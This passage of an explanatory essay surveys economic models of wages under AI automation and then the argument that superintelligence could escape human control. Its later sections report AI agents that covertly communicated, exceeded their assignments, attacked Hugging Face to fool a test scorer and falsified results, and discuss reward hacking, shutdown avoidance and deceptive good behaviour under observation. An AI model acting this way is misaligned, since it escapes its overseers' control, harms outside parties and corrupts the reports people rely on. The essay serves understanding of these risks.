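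Prices would change too. When machine time costs $80 an hour, a machine-made meal costs $8 and her $40 buys five of them. After five years machine time costs $2.50, a meal costs 25 cents, and her $1.25 still buys five. But her wage would buy less of anything that machines can't make cheaper, such as a flat in a city centre or the farmland used to grow the ingredients. It would also buy less if machines improved faster at her job than at making the things she buys. Whether wages would be enough to live on under full automation therefore depends a good deal on rents and the price of raw materials.

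How fast the ceiling falls depends on how fast the cost of running a model falls. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, point out that annual gains in chip performance per dollar slowed from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Algorithms have improved faster, with one estimate they cite for language models showing a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, or roughly a tripling every year. Halving the cost each year is thus within past experience, although these figures are for training a model rather than running one.

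The ceiling on wages can also start far above the current wage. Thompson and colleagues note that AI would cost orders of magnitude more than people for many tasks today. They cite the same study of computer vision that Acemoglu used, which found that even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would still be cheaper for some of the work decades from now.

Employers compare wages with the price of AI, which may be well above the cost of producing it. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company with a monopoly on AI charges more and sells less than competing firms would, so fewer workers lose their tasks and the wages of those who compete with AI fall less. The monopoly also makes the economy as a whole poorer.

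### When one task still needs people

The comparative advantage argument applies to workers whom machines could replace at some price. Workers are in a much stronger position if machines cannot do some necessary task at all.

Imagine an economy that needs equal amounts of ten kinds of task and has ten workers on each. Machines then take over nine of these tasks at no cost, and all 100 workers move to the tenth. They can do ten times as much of it as before, so output rises tenfold. By Amdahl's law, output cannot rise further, however much work the machines do. Since the machine work costs nothing, the workers receive all the income, and their average wage also rises tenfold.

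Once a machine can do the tenth task, labour no longer limits output, and the wage drops to the cost of that machine. In this example wages are highest just before full automation, so a long rise in wages would be poor evidence that full automation won't reduce them.

### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models both a rise and a fall in wages. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, the threshold eventually passes it and automation is complete. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people.

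Korinek and Suh think new tasks would not necessarily help, because new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can already do each of these steps can do the job as soon as somebody invents it.

In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks can partly substitute for one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if tasks must come in fixed proportions, as in the tenfold example. With the elasticity set at 0.5, as they assume, output in the model could rise a hundredfold when machines do 90 per cent of tasks without limit, because firms can partly make up for scarce human work by using far more machine work. The gain before full automation therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured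 for an economy like this.

Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds compared with investment. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, while investment gives them more capital to work with. The table shows long-run wage growth at different speeds of automation, calculated from Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values for the case in which people always have some tasks left to do.

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
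|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | none |

Faster automation is better for workers up to a rate of 9 per cent. Beyond that, investment can't keep up. The growth rates are not forecasts, since the 18 per cent figure follows directly from the assumptions. With nearly all tasks automated, a unit of capital yields half a unit of output a year, or 50 per cent. Korinek and Suh subtract 10 percentage points for wear and 4 for people's impatience, then halve the remaining 36 because households are reluctant to postpone spending.

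They also simulate complete automation. If it takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the process ends. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Under the chosen parameter values, the final wage is nearly two thirds below the starting one, while the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. In another simulation, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but people keep doing a long tail of others. Wages collapse again, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough capital to make labour scarce. Falling wages would therefore not prove that full automation had arrived or that the fall was permanent.

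### An economy that would not miss its workers

Restrepo studies what the economy would look like long after AGI, which he defines as the ability to do all human work with some finite amount of computing. He calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy, growing food or advancing science. All other work is "supplementary", which he suggests may include hospitality, literature, judging and academic economics.

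Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but this doesn't make wages rise, because employers would replace any worker whose pay exceeded the cost of replacing her. Output grows in step with computing power, the total wage bill levels off, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

Labour's share of income could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second and that all the economy's computers could perform about $10^{21}$. By those figures, which date from 2023 or earlier, the computers equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Their capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains, at which point his formula would cap labour's share at half. The share could fall much sooner if AI needs less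 computing than a brain does for the same job. It does for arithmetic, where Korinek and Suh put the brain's disadvantage at a factor of billions.

Restrepo's most surprising result is that workers as a group earn more than before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced as people did before, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive market, they would therefore stay outside the zone only if they earned at least that much. For example, without machines, an hour of the cook's work could produce five meals or one design, and with them her pay for that hour buys five meals or ten designs.

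The comparison is with an economy that has no computing at all. Thompson and colleagues reply that today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so the result does not show that they would gain from the remaining steps. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The argument also depends on the people in the zone having land and materials, for which they would have to compete with the AI economy. Restrepo concedes this, but answers that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. A worker who owns no land could still be worse off, because the total can rise while wages fall.

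Some of the gain or loss depends on how the economy reaches full automation. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate each task only when they have enough computing power to do so, and pay adjusts gradually. If algorithms are the constraint, firms can adopt each new one immediately. A translator might then earn more and more for the last kind of document that AI handles badly, and lose that income suddenly when a new algorithm handles it well.

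Restrepo's conclusion about the labour share depends on his assumption that enough computing can replace any worker. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes it for a single essential physical task. The title refers to the observation that machines find many easy human skills hard, such as walking over rough ground. Output now combines cognitive work $X_c$ and physical work $X_p$:

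$$Y = A\,X_c^{1-\beta}\,X_p^{\beta}$$

If only people can do the essential physical task, labour's share of income settles at $\beta$ however much cognitive work machines do. With $\beta$ equal to 0.2, workers receive a fifth of all income and wages rise as fast as output, but only for as long as machines cannot do that task. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also think that machines may take longer to take over manual work than cognitive work, but they expect the benefit to manual workers to be temporary. In their account, software is so easy to copy that the hardware running it becomes the scarce input, and the owners of computers and robots eventually receive nearly all the income.

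### Weak links and the speed of growth

Most of the results so far concern where the economy ends up. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) focuses more on how long it takes to get there. American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will raise it, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but their users' productivity has risen far less.

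In the economy with fixed proportions, if machines do 2 per cent of tasks for free, output rises by about 2 per cent. Software makes up about that share of American GDP. If machines do half of all tasks for free, output doubles. At 90 per cent of tasks it is ten times as high, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, which is why Jones says that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

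Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American data. They find that within single tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar with the two economists.

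Growth projections vary widely with the assumed speed of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites one in which AI makes output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the fastest scenario, in which everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, annual growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) considers even that too slow and expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier.

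Jones and his critics could therefore agree about weak links and still disagree about the economy in 2040. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents Jones's essay as a strong case for modest growth in the medium term. That case holds if automation continues at roughly its historical pace. But the historical pace is a poor guide if AI companies automate their own research first, as in the feedback loop, and the model can't be used to predict whether they will.

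### Replacing workers and finding new ideas

"Better at every job" can mean that machines might do everything people now do, but more cheaply, or that a superintelligence might also have ideas no human would have had. Writers on both sides often treat these as one event, although they can affect wages in opposite directions.

A machine that produced no new ideas but did an ordinary employee's work for a dollar an hour would cap most wages at a dollar an hour. A system that cost a million dollars an hour would replace hardly anybody, but if it discovered how to make fertiliser with a tenth of the energy, it would make every farmer more productive. In the equation at the start of this section, the first machine increases $M$ and the second increases $A$. Korinek and Suh accordingly find that automating research raises the returns to all factors, including wages. The distinction is less clear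 if the new idea is a better robot, which also makes replacement cheaper.

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's 2023 survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguishes two kinds of model. In the first, AI only helps to produce goods, so machines can in effect reproduce themselves, which usually raises growth and lowers labour's share of income. In the second, AI also produces knowledge, so machines improve themselves as well, and growth can become explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Some of these models reach infinite output at a finite date, so they must leave out some physical limit.

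Restrepo includes research and gets no explosion. In his model, if computing power grows at the rate $g_Q$, output eventually grows at

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and is unrelated to the labour share above. If computing power grows by 20 per cent a year and $\beta$ is 2, output grows by 30 per cent a year, of which 10 points come from better technology. Output growth is then fifteen times America's historical rate, but it stays constant.

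Growth is steady because Restrepo sets the growth rate of computing power outside the model. If firms instead spent a constant share of output on computers, better technology would buy more computing power, which would improve technology further. Growth would then accelerate without limit for any positive value of $\beta$. Thompson and colleagues also object to the fixed growth rate, but because they think the cost of chips may slow the accumulation of computing power so much that the AGI economy arrives very late. The growth of computing power probably affects the result more than anything Restrepo assumes about labour.

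None of these equations really describes superintelligence. Restrepo's AGI does the work that people do, and he notes that superintelligence is a different concept. His machines produce more research as computing power grows, but the research gets harder at the rate set by $\beta$, however clever the researcher is. A superintelligence might find ideas where people never looked, which would amount to a lower $\beta$, or it might run out of useful things to discover.

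### Better workers and better organisations

A machine could outperform every individual worker and still do worse than a firm. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes skill at tasks from the ability to work with others. Skill raises a firm's output at any size, while coordination determines how large the firm can grow before additional members get in one another's way.

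Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and writing scores, so a low average in either skill reduces it sharply. A lone coder has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. Coordinators are bad at both tasks and would look useless in any individual test, but they let a team grow from six to seven people and make everyone in it more productive.

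Without AI, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41, in units of the cost of running one copy of the AI. When AI matches the average person working alone, all 14 people keep their jobs, because teams of complementary people still do better than teams of identical machines. But the machines' output lowers prices, and pay falls to 2.90 for specialists and 1.30 for coordinators. When AI exceeds every human at both tasks but coordinates no better than before, specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48. The people with the worst test scores now earn the most, because they can raise the output of very capable machines.

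Coordination problems stop human firms from growing, because attention is limited, messages lose detail and colleagues want different things. Copies of one program might avoid much of this. Once coordination passes a certain threshold, each added copy makes the others more productive, with no limit to the gains, and a single giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output. Some people who coordinate work lose their jobs even if the AI is only moderately skilled.

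Imas and colleagues reserve "ASI" for AI that exceeds every person at both tasks and coordination. In their example, coordinators become unemployed once AI passes that threshold, while comparative advantage keeps specialists working in a small market. This may not last, since the example covers only AI just past the threshold. The example also assumes that people will accept very low pay. When Imas and colleagues raise the minimum pay workers will accept from a quarter of the cost of an AI copy to the full cost, and improve the AI's coordination, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

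The numbers are invented for illustration, but the distinction might explain why AI's high test scores have so far had little effect on employment. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that teams of AI agents fail on 41 to 87 per cent of benchmark tasks because of misunderstandings, lost context and poor checking. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Imas and colleagues count this as a coordination failure too. It was a failure from OpenAI's point of view, but it is rather unconvincing evidence that agents cannot work together in large numbers, because these agents did.

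### Minerals, trials, judges and athletes

Critics name several things that would hold back growth, or keep people employed, however capable the machines were.

Energy and materials are the most basic limits. Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that receives 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain human. The shortage limits the machines but also hurts workers, because it reduces the return on new capital and investment stops before it can raise wages again. Growth eventually stops too. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of energy and other limiting resources. Korinek and Suh's simulation holds technology fixed, which rules out discoveries that would expand supply, so their result is best read as a warning about what happens without them.

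A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whoever designs it. Jones adds that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. That is a fair description of computers so far, but choosing good hypotheses is an intellectual task, and a superintelligence would by definition be better at it. It might waste fewer trials and so need fewer, and it could run many at once, but it could not shorten the follow-up period. This delay slows new ideas much more than it slows the replacement of workers, so people could lose work before they benefit from the discoveries.

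Laws can also reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages rising even after machines could do everything, but they would have to account for a substantial part of what people buy. Slowing automation more generally could also benefit workers considerably, but it would sacrifice a growing share of output.

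People may still prefer to have some work done by other people. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive very good machines. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of sport, where spectators pay to watch human struggle. They also note that as people get richer, they spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment. If households always spent a fifth of their income on services they would accept only from people, workers would receive a fifth of national income. They might not share it evenly, since millions of fans can watch the same few athletes.

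Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, questions the usual assumption in market models that people's preferences are given. A superintelligent system might change what people want through persuasion, and regulators might be too slow to notice or unable to verify what it had done. A company selling AI therapy, for example, would have an interest in weakening its customers' taste for human therapists. Perrier also points out that such systems may copy or rewrite themselves and have no stable preferences of their own. All the wage models above assume that machines are property that does its owner's work at the going price, and they would be of little use if that were false.

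### Which figures would separate the models

The models agree about much of the present, so total employment and GDP will not show which is right for some time. An output gain of 4 per cent by 2040 would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be hard to detect among ordinary booms and recessions. Annual growth of 13 or 30 per cent would be obvious, but by then the models would not be needed to recognise it. More specific figures could help distinguish between the models earlier.

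| Model | Assumption behind the result | Early sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | tasks are poor substitutes, and automating nearly all of them takes decades | AI use soars, but AI's share of total spending stays small |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | human tasks have a maximum complexity | pay falls even in jobs that machines cannot do, as displaced workers move into them |
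| Restrepo | enough computing can replace any worker | pay in each job follows the cost of replacing the worker |
| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | one essential physical task stays human | labour's share levels off well above zero |
| Imas and colleagues | AI can pass a threshold in coordination | output per agent keeps rising as firms add agents |

The share of their budgets that firms spend on AI as its price falls can indicate how easily AI substitutes for other inputs, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If AI is a poor substitute, firms use more of it as it gets cheaper but spend a smaller share of their budgets on it. If it is a good substitute, the share rises. This test works only after adoption has settled down, because spending on any new technology rises while firms are still buying it for the first time.

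Labour's share of income is a poor test by itself. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that wages usually rise when labour's share falls. They attribute 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share, and estimate that the share is still above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. Those data come from economies in which production needed human workers. In Restrepo's model, too, labour's share falls while total wages are higher than before AGI. A better test would track wages and the labour share together, preferably by occupation, to see whether wages stop rising while output keeps growing.

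The most useful data series might be the cost of having AI do an hour of particular kinds of work to an employer's satisfaction, including the cost of checking it. Svanberg's study of computer vision made a similar estimate for one technology at one time. Measuring this cost every year for a few hundred jobs would show how far the ceiling it puts on wages is above current pay, and how quickly that ceiling is falling. It would also reveal any jobs that AI can't do with any amount of computing, which the models that keep wages rising depend on.

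## Why do some researchers expect superintelligence to escape human control?

Some AI researchers and philosophers doubt that a superintelligence would remain anyone's property, doing its owner's work as machines do in economists' models of full automation. They fear loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems, and some expect it to end in human extinction. Their argument has six premises.

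1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. These systems will pursue goals.
3. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
4. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
6. A far more capable system with the wrong goals could prevail over people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the most confident version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others who take the argument seriously are much less sure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised this estimate to more than 10 per cent.

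### Will people build such systems, and will they have goals?

The first premise depends partly on how fast AI progresses, but the argument doesn't require ASI in Bostrom's sense. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems must also make plans and understand how power over people would affect those plans. They could still be bad at many other tasks.

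People might decide not to build superintelligence. Carlsmith points out that people have largely refrained from cloning humans, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. But a machine that can do an engineer's work is worth at least an engineer's salary, far more than a human clone would earn its maker, so governments would probably have to impose restraint.

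The second premise looks doubtful for a chatbot that answers a question and stops. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves open whether a highly capable AI must have goals, but he expects people to build systems that do, because a program that can carry out a complicated plan by itself can replace a worker. Companies already build such systems by connecting a language model to software that executes its plans and reports the results. A "goal" here is just an outcome the system steers towards, as a chess program steers towards checkmate.

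A system can have goals in this thin sense without pursuing any one of them above all else. Many versions of the argument assume that an advanced system will act as if it were maximising a single quantity, which people clearly don't do. Carlsmith tries to avoid this assumption by relying only on planning. This makes his second premise easier to accept, but the more loosely a system holds its goals, the less one can predict from the fact that it has them.

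### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a machine clever enough to outwit everybody would not necessarily understand that it should not harm them. The paper's orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach.

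Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. The same skill can serve opposite goals. For example, a programmer could alter a chess program so that it tries to lose, and the program would still need to look just as many moves ahead.

Some philosophers believe that there are objective moral truths and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. If they are right, a superintelligence might become good through reasoning alone. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to understand morality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future suffering except what falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants, and the same ability would make a hostile machine dangerous.

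The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Both versions are claims about what is possible, so they remove one reason for optimism without showing that bad goals are likely.

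### Reasons to gain power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so he expects many intelligent agents to adopt them. These aims are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources for checking repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them.

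Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks this argument relies on motives that machines would not have. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Machines did not evolve, so they would want to dominate people only if somebody gave them that desire.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it places no value on its life, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for such behavior, because people file their tax returns without feeling any drive to do so. LeCun's better argument is that designers can build limits into a machine's objectives, so that it would rather let a person switch it off than hurt them. The fifth premise concerns whether designers can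 do this reliably.

Thorstad (2026) makes a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that showing power is useful to most agents does not show that they will seek it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument also depends on the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, whereas hardly anyone who wants a salary also wants to rule the world.

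In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open. As a much simpler case than their theorems cover, suppose a machine can either shut down or stay on and reach any one of 99 other states, and that it values the 100 states at random. Shutdown will be its favourite in one case out of 100, and in the other 99 it does better by staying on.

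Thorstad replies that training does not assign values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at the roadside than to help her across, but this doesn't make a passer-by likely to harm her. He also shows that the counting method has odd consequences. If designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep, the same theorem would favour going there and staying.

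Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He models complete ignorance of an agent's goals by assigning its values at random, and finds that power is useful for most of them. But we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Medical school and law school, for example, lead to different careers, and neither includes everything the other offers. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since that would let it bring about almost any outcome. The thesis is therefore a better guide to superintelligence than to weaker systems, but only if training leaves the system's goals close to random.

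### Does training produce the intended goals?

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Nobody can write human values as a formula, so developers reward a system for behaviour they approve of and adjust it to earn more reward.

Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head, which kept it from seeing any. In other cases the reward is right, but the system learns to pursue something that only coincided with it during training. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to seek the keys themselves. In a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

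Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, and in doing so gave humans a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. Humans later used their intelligence to invent sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to satisfy the tastes it acquires in training in equally unforeseen ways, most of which would not include people. Developers could not find the problem by inspecting the model, because a modern model consists of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands.

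The comparison is imperfect, since evolution had no foresight and developers can test a model and change its training. Thorstad also objects that the agents in the standard examples were very simple. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including a great deal about right and wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused for the right reasons.

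His test shows that the model knew what people would want. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system could know this and not care. A good answer in conversation is also weak evidence of what the model would do halfway through a long task. And a system might behave well because it expects someone to be watching. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as one precondition for the danger that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term aims might cooperate for years after its release, because an early attempt to gain power would risk detection.

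If an aligned system and a patient deceiver would both behave well, as this reply implies, then behaviour alone can't confirm or refute the theory. Researchers would need to identify a system's goals by examining its internal workings, which they cannot yet do with much confidence.

### Could a superintelligence actually prevail?

The fate of chimpanzees, like that of Bostrom's gorillas, depends on people, supposedly because people are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes largely from tools, culture and cooperation, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, so intelligence may give less power than the comparison suggests.

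A machine seeking power would need money, computing power and probably human help, and it would have to hide what it was doing. Its opponents would include organisations with their own AI systems. Carlsmith stresses that outperforming the best individual workers would not be enough to beat the best human organisations. Some routes to power are slow and conspicuous. A chip factory, for instance, costs billions of dollars and is hard to build in secret.

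By the time superintelligent systems exist, people may already have removed these obstacles by letting AI run factories, laboratories and power grids. A system could also gain wealth and influence by selling services. Many copies of one program might cooperate more closely than the members of any human organisation can. Humans could lose control even if no single machine took over, just as chimpanzees are powerless against humans even though no one person or government rules the world.

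Bostrom expects a superintelligence without serious rivals to acquire almost unlimited resources, but he says that strategic considerations among several powerful agents are not fully understood. The sixth premise therefore depends on the speed of progress and how much authority people hand over, as well as on intelligence. I think it is plausible for a machine that already runs much of the economy, but much less certain for one that starts in a laboratory.

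### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's agents provided some evidence about these premises when they broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the incident to a cyber-security test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents meant to work in isolation, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack, apparently mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer.

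The agents pursued an aim over several days and looked for information and allies to help achieve it, much as the second and fourth premises would predict. They showed less sign of self-preservation, and some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to help the group. Bostrom had allowed for this in 2012, when he wrote that easily copied software need not care much about the survival of any one copy.

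The incident is also evidence for the fifth premise, because OpenAI had not wanted its agents to attack another company. METR found agents that joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. A model's sensible answers about right and wrong are therefore weaker grounds for trusting it. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsification, all of it small-scale.

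The agents were trying to get a passing score, and there is no sign that they were seeking power over people. The test required them to hack something, and an agent with an impossible task could not pass honestly. At most about 6 per cent of the agents OpenAI launched used the message board, though most of those active on it at the peak of the attack took part. A student who steals an exam paper has done something seriously wrong, but nobody would infer that she would overthrow the government if she could. The incident therefore does not undermine Thorstad's distinction between ordinary and catastrophic misalignment.

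The investigation was also limited because its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They found it easier to establish what the agents under investigation did than what in those agents' training caused it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models and search the training data for similar incidents. It would also help to train models without parts of that data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

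The attack by OpenAI's agents is good evidence that AI can break rules on a large scale without being told to, and that current training does not reliably prevent this. But the agents were well below superintelligence, so the attack doesn't show what a superintelligence would want. More capable systems might understand their developers' intentions better and respect them more, or they might get better at evading them. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

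### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith gave a probability for each step in his own version of the argument, assuming that all the earlier steps had come true. His version uses orthogonality and instrumental convergence as background to the third step.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful, planning AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
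| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power, with very damaging effects | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a total of about 5 per cent, even though no step has a probability below 40 per cent. Small increases in the first five figures, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, would roughly double the total to slightly more than 10 per cent.

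The figures can be multiplied because each one takes the earlier steps as given. Multiplying can give a badly wrong answer if someone judges each premise separately. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is hard, the same chance that AI systems will seek power, and the same chance that they would succeed. If the three premises are independent, like coin tosses, the chance that all are true is 12.5 per cent.

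But the premises may share a cause. Imagine that there is an even chance that advanced AI is fundamentally hard to control. If it is, each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each premise on its own still has a probability of 50 per cent, but the chance that all three are true is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^3 = 0.365$$

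or almost three times the earlier figure. The correct numbers to multiply would be 50, 82 and 89 per cent, because learning that one premise is true makes the others more likely. People who break an argument into steps can easily forget to raise the later figures enough. Dependence can also lower the total. A disaster that fell short of catastrophe might frighten governments into strict controls, for example, so that the fourth step makes the fifth less likely.

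In a reply, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave a rough estimate of 77 per cent and suspected that even this was too low, partly because of errors of this kind. Multiplying six probabilities together can't explain most of the gap, because they would have to average about 96 per cent to produce 77 per cent, and Carlsmith's average about 61. Soares accepted that the two of them must disagree about AI itself.

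*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that disaster requires all six conditions in Carlsmith's model, while in later work Soares treats any one of several conditions as enough. If a good outcome required five independent successes, each with an 80 per cent chance, its probability would be only 33 per cent. Listing the steps to disaster therefore tends to produce a lower estimate of the risk than listing the steps to safety. Carlsmith's figure also covers only one route to catastrophe, so any other routes would add to the total risk.

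### What experts estimate

In several surveys, respondents have estimated the total risk directly. In 2023, AI Impacts gave different groups of AI researchers different versions of the question. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts debated such risks for months. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

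| Respondents | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet its median is twice as high, which suggests that the wording affected the answers, as it did in the same survey's questions about automation. The answers also varied widely. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of the AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly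 half of this group still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part in its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey's estimates are too high, but nobody knows how many did.

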